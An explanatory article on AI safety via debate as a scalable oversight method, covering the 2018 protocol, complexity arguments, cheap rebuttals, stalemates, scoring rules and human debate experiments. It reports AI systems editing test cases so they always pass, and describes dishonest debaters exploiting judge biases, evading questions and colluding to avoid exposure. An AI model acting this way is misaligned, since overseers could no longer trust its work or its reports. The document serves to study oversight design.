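# Cheap Rebuttals and Stalled Judges in AI Debate

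## How a debate between two AIs is meant to help a weaker judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing verdicts on a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI) who knows less than they do decides which one is right. The verdict serves as the reward in training, so the debaters learn to argue in whatever way wins. The hope is that arguing honestly is what wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, and theoretical work still starts from their version of debate.

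### Why people cannot simply check the work

Developers commonly steer language models with human feedback. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the human's job changes as tasks get harder. For an easy task, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the model to imitate. For a harder one, a person may be unable to do the task but still able to recognise a good result, so people compare the model's outputs instead. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works only as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

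People often cannot check long and complex work. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one contract does what the client wanted, and their work would yield a single training example. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. It was never told not to do this, and the finished paper may look respectable.

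Mistaken ratings do lasting damage because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured software tasks, AI systems often learn to edit the test cases so that they always pass, which is easier than solving the problem. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to give accurate feedback to a capable system when its human judges have limited skill and time.

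A second AI can help by pointing out flaws. A lawyer shown only a few suspect lines of the contract can quickly tell whether they contain a mistake. But the criticism may itself be wrong in a way the lawyer cannot see, so someone has to criticise it in turn. In a debate, the two AIs keep answering each other until their disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

### The 2018 game

The simplest version of the game runs as follows:

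1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Each debater receives a reward for winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

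The last rule makes the game zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both appear honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to build into the reward. Without one, the two could collude on lies that fit together.

Developers train the model by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. Copies of the model debate each other many times, and developers use the verdicts to teach it to make winning moves. If human time is too expensive, they can train another model to predict the human verdict. Once training is over, they can stop the game after step 2 and just use the answer.

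Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After each statement, the judge might have wrongly thought the question was settled. The debate ends when one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

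The two debaters never list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. All the possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks the branch that helps it most, so the result on that one path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can estimate which of two Go professionals is better by watching a single game, without understanding the moves. The limitation is that a debater may not switch to a different path. If Alice gives up on Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

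### From a pull request to a version number

In a recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, then split one of those, and so on until the judge can check what is left directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to train an AI to write large pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a shared body of code. Having an expert review every one would cost too much, so one debater writes the pull request and the other reviews it for faults.

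The reviewing debater first claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. This narrows the dispute from the whole pull request to one function and one input. The coding debater traces through the function on that input and argues that the value is correct. The reviewing debater then picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function (ready-made code from elsewhere), and says that the library does not behave as the coding debater claimed. The coding debater cites the library's documentation. The reviewing debater replies that the production environment, where the code will run, has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

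The judge can then look up the version number. The judge has not read the pull request and does not need to understand it.

A version mismatch alone would not settle whether the pull request is correct, since the function might still return the right value. It matters because the coding debater chose to rest the defence on the documentation, and a debater with a better defence would have used it. The inference from the version number back to the first claim about the pull request therefore depends on how well both sides argued. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a computation, far too large to run, in which a judge rules on every possible line of argument. Good debaters are supposed to reach the same verdict by arguing just one line.

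### The premise that lying is harder than refuting

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that could be true in one setting and false in another. Seven years later, Shah and colleagues still listed it as a key requirement that researchers were trying to establish.

The intuition behind debate is that a lie has to be consistent with the facts around it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, describes an informal game in which two people see a photograph and a third, the judge, does not. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob has to say something else, so he claims that the picture shows a dog in the grass and that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice points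 out that there should then be more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is none. Bob has to support each lie with another, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. OpenAI found that the honest player tended to win, and usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar.

The premise holds only if the judge gets the final, narrow question right. This is much easier than judging the original answer, but the judge can still fail. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate about advanced mathematics may come down to a step full of terms the judge doesn't know. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over many rounds of training. Systematic errors are the concern, because a debater can learn to exploit them.

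The premise also depends on assumptions about the debaters. They must be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. The honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge. Both must play close to their best, which training may not achieve. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to catch lies because they get no practice, and then lose for a while to a debater that starts lying again.

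Finally, the debate must be short, and by the last statement, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues write that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. They thought this failure would at least be easy to detect by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. But even when it is detected, a judge who sides with whoever spoke last still gives the debaters no reason to prefer a true reply to a false one.

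### What perfect play could achieve

The theoretical case for debate uses computational complexity, the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat such methods as fast. An exponential-time method may take twice as long with each digit added to the question, so it soon becomes impractical.

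P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if it could not have found the proof itself. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the familiar comparison with a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes all of P and NP, as well as questions such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

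Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and ask what it can decide with help. Alone, H can answer questions in P. If one AI supplies an answer x and H only has to check it, H can answer questions in NP. If a second AI can then reply with y, the first AI wins if there is some x such that, for every reply y, H still accepts. Each further statement adds another "there is some" or "for every" and lets H answer a harder class of questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both AIs play optimally, H can answer any question in PSPACE.

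Counting primes shows how debate can let a weak judge settle a very large question. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^200. The judge, H, can't check every number, so Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. Subtracting that from the total gives the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 200 splits, a single number remains, and H tests whether it is prime. Apart from that one test, H only has to add and subtract.

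The debaters have a far harder job. Alice needs the true count for each half to split a range, and Bob needs both counts to know which of hers is false. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 2^100 steps for numbers of this size, which is more than any computer could perform. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, object that the honest debater may then have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and that the theory leaves open whether a dishonest debater gains an advantage once computing power is limited. With limited computing power, Bob may be sure that Alice's total is wrong but not know which half to attack, a situation that researchers call an obfuscated argument.

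Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". The results show that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck in principle, but not that any trainable AI could play the game well enough. The idea that the classes get ever harder is also partly conjecture, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most computer scientists believe they do. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96% on 24 November, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a related algebraic conjecture.

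### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol, the set of rules for a particular game, works if it is complete and sound. It is complete if Alice can win with any correct claim by arguing honestly, no matter what Bob does. It is sound if Bob can beat any incorrect claim by arguing honestly, no matter what Alice does.

Judges and debaters may behave randomly, so the formal version uses probabilities. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix two numbers, c above one half and s below it. For a correct claim, an honest Alice must get the judge to accept with probability at least c against every possible Bob. For an incorrect claim, an honest Bob must keep that probability at or below s against every possible Alice. The gap between c and s matters because repeating the debate widens it. If the honest side wins each debate with probability two thirds, it wins a majority of three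 independent debates about 74% of the time, and more debates raise that percentage.

Their definition also limits the honest debater's computing time but not the dishonest one's, so one can prove or disprove the premise about lying for a given set of rules. The definition separates two ways a debate can fail. Completeness fails if a dishonest Bob can always answer a true argument with something the judge cannot dismiss, and soundness fails if a dishonest Alice can always keep the judge from rejecting a false claim.

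### The first experiment

In 2018 language models could not yet hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier trained to guess a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. The debaters, two search programs, saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

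The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the six pixels came from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. OpenAI explained the gain by saying that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose from ten digits when guessing alone and only two in the debate, although the liar could pick the most promising false digit. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Both rates are still above the judge's unaided accuracy, but much of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one digit.

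Researchers have since studied debates in ordinary language, with people and language models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. A dishonest debater using language can make up evidence, which was impossible in the MNIST game. There, it could choose pixels to mislead the judge, but every pixel it revealed was really in the image.

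## Cheap rebuttals, and when they leave the judge unable to decide

Language also lets a debater answer a good argument without refuting it. In the earlier example of the pull request, suppose the reviewing debater says a function crashes when it receives an empty list. The coding debater replies that the rest of the program never passes it an empty list. The reviewing debater says this can happen after a network timeout. The coding debater says a timeout stops the program before it gets that far. Each reply is one sentence long and sounds like something a programmer would know. The judge, who has not read the code, still cannot tell whether the function is safe.

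### What makes a rebuttal cheap

A cheap rebuttal is a reply that takes little effort, looks plausible to the judge and does not settle whether the argument it answers is sound. Whether a reply is cheap depends on the judge. The coding debater's last statement may well be true, but it settles nothing for a judge who can't check it. A judge who could disconnect the network and watch what the program does could use the same statement to settle the point within a minute.

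Many familiar fallacies make good cheap rebuttals. One is the straw man, an attack on a distorted version of what the opponent said. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives a courtroom example. The defence argues that one timestamp is uncertain, and the other side replies that the defence is really asking the court to ignore all electronic evidence. This reply takes only a moment to say, and it doesn't help the court judge whether the timestamp is reliable.

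The cost of defence is the words, time or computing power a debater must spend, or the reward it must risk, to keep a challenged claim standing. In the exchange about the empty list, each side spends one sentence per reply. Under the 2018 rules it risks almost nothing, because the reward depends only on the final verdict, so a debater who is already losing can't lose any more by adding another bad reply.

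A debate ends in a stalemate if the judge has no better grounds for a verdict than before it began, or decides by who spoke last. The judge may stay undecided throughout, or may be convinced by each new statement in turn. A judge who keeps changing sides may feel confident the whole time and so not notice the problem.

### Stalemates, mistakes and open questions

Cheap rebuttals can cause a stalemate, but they can also cause a different failure, in which the judge comes to believe something false. Suppose the function is unsafe, but the judge accepts the claim about timeouts and would go on accepting it whatever the reviewing debater said next. Asking for the judge's opinion after each statement would reveal a judge who keeps changing sides, but it would not reveal this mistake, because the wrong verdict is stable.

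Sometimes a judge is right to remain undecided. In the comments on a 2020 post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski gives the example of asking what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. No argument could establish the answer. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that debate should aim for the answer we would want from the AIs if we knew everything they know. Here that answer is that nobody can tell. The same standard helps us tell whether the debate is at fault when a judge can't decide. A judge who knew everything the debaters know would still be unsure about Plato's lunch but would reach a verdict on the pull request, so the debate is at fault for the actual judge's uncertainty about the pull request.

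This test can be hard to apply from outside. Another commenter on Demski's post describes a street argument about whether the universe needs God to explain it. One side asks who created God, the other says that God has always existed, and the first asks why the universe can't always have existed. The commenter thinks the question is easy but its answer needs a long explanation, which would make the exchange a stalemate. Someone who thinks the evidence leaves the question open would disagree, and no one can tell from the transcript alone which of them is right.

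Cheap rebuttals also differ from obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater can't find the flaw. The honest debater may know exactly what is wrong with a cheap rebuttal and say so, but the judge can't tell this correct explanation from the opponent's next plausible reply.

### Stalemates in which nobody lies

A debate can end in a stalemate even if every statement in it is true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show this with a simplified model called feature debate, which resembles the MNIST game. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1 and depends on these features. Both debaters see the whole list, and each states an answer. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with correct probabilities for all the possible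 worlds and updates them correctly, but ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate gains what the other loses.

Lying about a feature doesn't help a debater in this model, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check that one feature. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the true answer wins. If it depends on even one more feature, the debate can end in a completely wrong answer.

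Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the relevant features equal 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. As long as one relevant feature is hidden, the count is equally likely to be odd or even, so the judge's estimate stays at exactly one half no matter how many other features the debaters reveal. If neither debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, the best answer to give is "one half", which is certain to be wrong because the true answer is yes or no.

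Now suppose that 1s are rare. Each of six relevant features has a 1% chance of being 1, but all six happen to be 1. The judge begins 94% sure that the number of 1s is even. A debater reveals the first 1, and the judge becomes 95% sure that the number is odd. The opponent reveals a second, and the judge becomes 96% sure that it is even. The judge's arithmetic is correct, yet the judge keeps switching between confident and opposite beliefs. If the debate stops while relevant features are still hidden, whoever speaks last can choose whether to flip the verdict once more.

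Kovařík and Carey also describe how a debater can stall. Suppose the answer depends on an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, and both are present. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, one problem takes k separate facts to explain away. The dishonest debater makes one true statement in a single turn, and the honest debater needs k turns to answer it. After a few such exchanges, the judge runs out of patience and relies on a first impression of the topic.

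Reversing the speaking order can reveal such failures. If the judge would end at 0.3 when one debater speaks last and at 0.7 when the other does, at least one of those estimates must be off by 0.2 or more. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if the order matters a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Order does seem to matter for language models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a significant bias in favour of the second debater when the two spoke in turn. Other debates may favour the first speaker, if the judge sticks with whatever came first.

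The order of the arguments doesn't matter when they are independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a particular car roughly are. Each argument moves the judge by the same amount (measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds) whatever the judge has already heard, so both debaters use their strongest arguments. If each begins with its strongest, the judge can stop once the side that is behind could no longer catch up. Rebuttals don't fit this pattern, because a rebuttal is meant to cancel an earlier argument.

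### Defeaters, pseudo-defeaters and the last word

The judge in feature debate reasons almost perfectly, but Demski begins with one who doesn't. In the example, someone uses an AI to plan a short route through many cities, but approves any route that the AI describes with a word like "democratic" or "peaceful" and forgets to check the distance. Demski admits that the example is absurd but thinks that people have similar weaknesses. The hope is that people can correct such errors when someone explains them well enough.

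A defeater is a reply that shows that an argument or proposal is bad. Demski takes the idea from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that there is always some way to explain to a person why a terrible outcome is terrible. If so, people could avoid terrible proposals by asking an AI for defeaters. But an AI trained only to object would learn to make clever objections to everything, and nobody has a reliable way to pick out the genuine ones.

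Demski therefore assumes that "defeaters have defeaters", meaning that for every bad argument, some explanation shows why it is bad, and that this also holds for objections, replies to objections, and so on. A commenter pointed out that this requires more than Armstrong's conjecture. The flaw must have a simple description, and the judge must also be able to see that the description fits the argument.

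Even if the assumption holds, it does not cover good arguments. A pseudo-defeater is a reply that seems to the judge to show that an argument is bad, but does not. Demski worries that every argument, good or bad, has one. Demski intends this as a cautious assumption. Among all the things an AI could write, there may well be something that would talk a given person out of any given belief.

If a convincing reply is always available, a debater on the losing side has a strong incentive to keep going. Under the usual zero-sum rules, conceding means certain defeat, while continuing gives roughly an even chance of having the last word, because neither debater knows when the debate will end. The opponent can then do the same, and the verdict flips back and forth until time runs out. One commenter imagines the explanations doubling in length, from 10 minutes to 20, 40 and 80, each giving a convincing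 account of why the previous one sounded right but was wrong.

### Making a refuted reply cost two points

Demski's remedy is to make defence riskier through the scoring. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns. The debate ends with some probability after each turn, or when neither has more to say. The judge assesses each new reply assuming that nobody will refute it. An apparent defeater earns its author 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent. Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, earns 0.

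In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the first AI gets −2 and the second gets +1. The first AI then says that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would hardly eat any donuts. The judge is convinced again, the second AI concedes, and both finish on −1. If the second AI had foreseen the reply about Sally, it would have done better to concede at once and finish on 0.

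Let r be the chance that the opponent refutes a reply. A convincing reply is worth 1 − 2r points on average, counting only that reply and the next turn. Replying is therefore better than conceding at r = 0.3, where the average is +0.4, but worse at r = 0.6, where it is −0.2. Points lost earlier don't change this calculation, so a debater who has told one lie has no extra reason to tell another.

The penalty has to be larger than the prize because the debate might end before the opponent can answer. Suppose the opponent will always refute a false reply if it gets another turn, and the debate ends with probability p after each turn. If the penalty is 1, the same as the prize, a false reply earns an average of 1 − (1 − p) = p points, which is always positive. When p is 0.1, that is 0.1 points. If the penalty is 2, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, or −0.8 points when p is 0.1. With this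 larger penalty, lying loses points on average as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

These rules have an honest equilibrium, meaning that if both debaters argue honestly, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. This is because an honest opponent will concede to a true reply and refute a false one. Demski sees another possible advantage. Both debaters are supposed to be honest under the new scoring, so if developers ever had a tool that could detect lies inside a model, they could penalise every lie it found. In ordinary debate, developers can't simply punish lying, because one side is supposed to defend a wrong answer.

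Under the same formula, an honest debater may also stay silent. Suppose the first debater lies, and the second can refute the lie but thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will find a pseudo-defeater. A true reply is then worth −0.2, so the second debater concedes and the lie goes unchallenged. Shah raised this objection and noted that under zero-sum rules the second debater would at least have replied. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". To prevent it, the chance of finding a pseudo-defeater would have to be below 50% in every case, which is a demanding requirement.

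The failure would also be hard to notice. Honest debaters concede early under these rules because they have nothing to object to. A debate may therefore end after one statement because the answer was good, or because the opponent was afraid to challenge it. Demski points out that early concessions also give debaters less practice at refuting lies.

### Shah's case that no scoring rule is enough

Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring already makes honesty win, given the right premises:

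1. Every dishonest argument has a defeater.
2. The honest debater can find it.
3. Every line of argument eventually reaches an honest argument that has no convincing answer.
4. The debate is long enough to get there.

The first two premises imply that the honest debater can always reply to a lie, and the other two imply that the dishonest debater eventually runs out of replies. The honest debater therefore replies last and wins, so the debate needs no special penalty.

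Demski replied that a debater on the wrong side might still lie, since it has nothing to lose. If the opponent has already given the best answer, an honest second debater can only concede. A debater that lies only when it would otherwise have to concede would do at least as well as one that is always honest, and slightly better if the opponent sometimes misses a refutation. Shah's objection to this strategy is that some honest arguments have no convincing false answer. The more often a debater can expect to find a convincing false answer, the weaker its incentive to be honest.

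Everything then depends on the third premise. Suppose it is false, and every argument, good or bad, has a convincing answer. The debaters can observe only what they say and how the judge reacts, so nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones. For any honest strategy, there should be another that sometimes lies and scores just as well. Therefore, no score based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. Shah instead expected that either the second debater would concede after the first spoke, or both would keep replying until the last word decided the debate.

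This argument is informal, but it applies to any reward or penalty that depends only on what convinces the judge, including Demski's. A larger penalty can change how often the debaters reply, but it can't make the true reply more attractive than the false one if the judge reacts to both in the same way.

Shah's case for honesty also depends on a rule that debaters must respond to each other's claims. Demski illustrates this with a debate about 2 + 2. One debater says the answer is 4 and supports it with three steps: 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the first debater's steps is wrong, the second debater says it doesn't know and asks which of its own steps is wrong. If the debate then turns to those steps, the second debater can keep defending them in the same way forever. Shah preferred rules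 that require each debater to attack the other's steps, which would rule out this kind of evasion.

Demski and Shah both changed their minds during the exchange. Demski added a note to the post conceding that it gives little reason to prefer the new scoring. If a dishonest debater can argue forever, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, which is a bigger problem than the scoring. Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions do not imply factored cognition, the idea that people can reach or check correct answers by breaking questions into smaller ones. Shah had also suggested that a judge could check the best arguments after a single round, but came to see why this might fail if the judge is easily manipulated.

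### If false replies are only harder to find

Demski did not want to assume that some honest arguments have no convincing answer, and instead assumed that false answers always exist but are harder to find than true ones. Perfect debaters would find them anyway, but the difficulty might matter during training. A model that had learned to argue honestly would lose whenever it lied badly. To start lying well, it would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step", one of the many small adjustments that make up training. Demski offered this as the best version of the argument, but doubted that anyone could become confident in its assumptions.

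Experience with training so far gives little reason to rely on this difference in difficulty alone. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debaters trained with current models and methods will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them, for instance with word limits.

A shortage of arguments on the wrong side can help the judge even when the debaters are perfect. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually raised or lowered productivity. Two economists with opposite biases each submit four historical examples. Suppose one has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from the fact that they did. But if the politician announces an arbitrary preference,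 such as for countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

One of their general rules is to publish a random ranking of all possible submissions and choose whichever side submits the higher-ranked one, so the judge doesn't have to weigh the arguments. If each economist submitted a single example, the side with 8 of the 40 examples would win 20% of the time. With sets of four, that side would have 70 possible submissions against the other side's 35,960 and would win only about 0.2% of the time.

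The politician does have to check them, though. In the example, an economist whose case doesn't support the claimed side loses immediately. Heckett and Conitzer assume throughout that the facts limit what each side can say. A cheap rebuttal escapes this limit because the judge can't check it. The dishonest debater no longer has fewer replies to choose from if it can invent plausible ones as fast as the honest debater can find true ones.

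### Letting the judge say "I don't know"

Penalising both debaters when the judge can't decide might discourage stalemates, but Vojtěch Kovařík, in an argument that Demski quotes, warns that it could also stop debaters from pointing out real flaws. Suppose that mentioning a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw would improve a debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but may do better to stay silent if it means that both sides lose.

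Suppose the debate is otherwise even and the 5% improvement applies only if the judge isn't confused. A debater who mentions the flaw then wins 55% of the 90% of debates in which the judge isn't confused, or 49.5% overall. Counting a draw as half a win adds 5 points, which brings the total to 54.5%, compared with 50% for staying silent. If confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, the total stays at 49.5%, so silence is slightly better and the debater has a reason to hide the flaw that the judge most needs to hear about.

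Kovařík and Carey describe a related danger: when an inconclusive debate hurts both sides, the debaters may agree not to expose each other. Giving each side half the reward for a draw creates another problem, because a debater with only a 20% chance of winning then gains by deliberately confusing the judge. Kovařík and Carey note that losing players in games like Go already complicate the position to make the result less predictable.

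Shah suggested letting the judge answer "I don't know", in which case the debaters would split the reward or both get nothing. Splitting the reward amounts to a draw, while giving both nothing has the problem Kovařík describes, since each does as badly as if they had lost. Demski objected that a manipulated judge doesn't feel uncertain. The option helps a judge who is stuck at one half, but a judge who finds every new statement convincing will never use it.

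People may also need encouragement to abstain. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), researchers let human judges abstain. After a pilot round, they asked the judges what would make them abstain more often when unsure. They then changed the payments and told the judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task.

An AI judge can leave single points undecided instead of the whole debate. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a language model considers each challenge together with its reply, then finds the challenge valid, finds the reply valid or marks the point as unresolved. Someone still has to assign the burden of proof, which determines the side an unresolved point counts against.

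In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge states a probability for each answer, and the scoring rule gives the best average score to judges who report what they believe. The judge also loses 0.05 points per turn, to encourage stopping when another turn would add too little information. This gives a judge stuck at 50% a reason to end the debate, but a judge whose probabilities keep swinging has less reason to stop, because each new statement seems informative enough to justify the lost points.

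## Evasion, ambiguity and cross-examination

Besides scoring rules, which change what a debater gains by replying, a debate can have rules about which replies are allowed. Researchers at OpenAI developed rules of this kind in 2019 and 2020. They ran debates between people, watched for tricks that helped the dishonest side, and wrote a new rule against each one. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the early debates and the first full set of rules. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the rules as they stood at the end of 2020.

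### Physics puzzles and expert debaters

The team studied people because supervising a human expert raises a similar problem to supervising an AI. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist can get paid for lazy or wrong answers. If a set of rules could make the physicist answer honestly, developers might use the same rules to train an AI that knows more than they do.

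In each debate, two people who understood a question argued in front of a judge who did not. One was honest throughout and defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, taking at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not one so slight that only a large statistical comparison could detect it. They don't report an overall accuracy for their final rules.

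The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of physical concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in a glass of water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.

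Suitable questions were hard to find because each one had to fool careful judges but not the debaters, and had to have exactly one right answer. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could convincingly explain why. Other questions seemed suitable until someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for a second answer.

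At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. Many of these workers rushed. The team then found smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so careless judging was not the only problem. In later experiments, online workers could judge only if they answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debates hard.

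### Dodging, steering and looping

An honest debater should be able to win by leading the judge to the flaw in the opponent's case. In the early debates, dishonest debaters often prevented this by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them or complaining that they were too vague. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked an unrelated question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. Asking for a definition is an effective cheap rebuttal because honest debaters sometimes need to do it too.

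Dishonest debaters could also steer the discussion by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. Even if each of their claims was true, the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking the opponent's framework instead of presenting a better one.

Barnes and colleagues replaced free conversation with structured rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims and has a limit of 250 characters, including the conclusion.
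2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

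A debater can no longer ignore an objection, and challenging a sound one means risking the whole debate on a narrow point that the judge may be able to settle. Since both sides write at the same time, neither can use its turn to change the subject. Both must also make a positive case. To test the rules under unfavorable conditions, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

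The rules still encourage some weak objections, because a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. Barnes and colleagues were also unsure how judges should treat unchallenged claims, a question about the burden of proof.

If the opponent's claims were all true but didn't support the conclusion, structured rounds left the honest debater with no false claim to challenge. The later rules therefore add a question to every round: given the claims made so far, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater can choose to debate this question and explain why the opponent's argument is misleading.

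A dishonest debater could also stall by returning to earlier questions. Suppose a coin flip decides which debater chooses the next topic. The honest debater narrows the dispute after winning a flip, but the dishonest debater brings back an earlier question after winning the next. The debate may then never reach a claim that the judge can check.

The remedy was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. After each round, both say whether they would accept this loss to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater takes the loss and chooses the topic. If both would, one of them is picked at random to do so.

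These recursion payments measure the burden of defence in points, but the right deduction for each choice is hard to set. Suppose a win earns 1 point and each choice loses 0.01. A debater who is sure to lose could repeat a question 100 times before the deductions added up to the value of a win. But the same deduction would be too large for the debate about counting primes described earlier, which needs about 200 splits. An honest debater who bore the deductions for all of them would lose 2 points to win 1.

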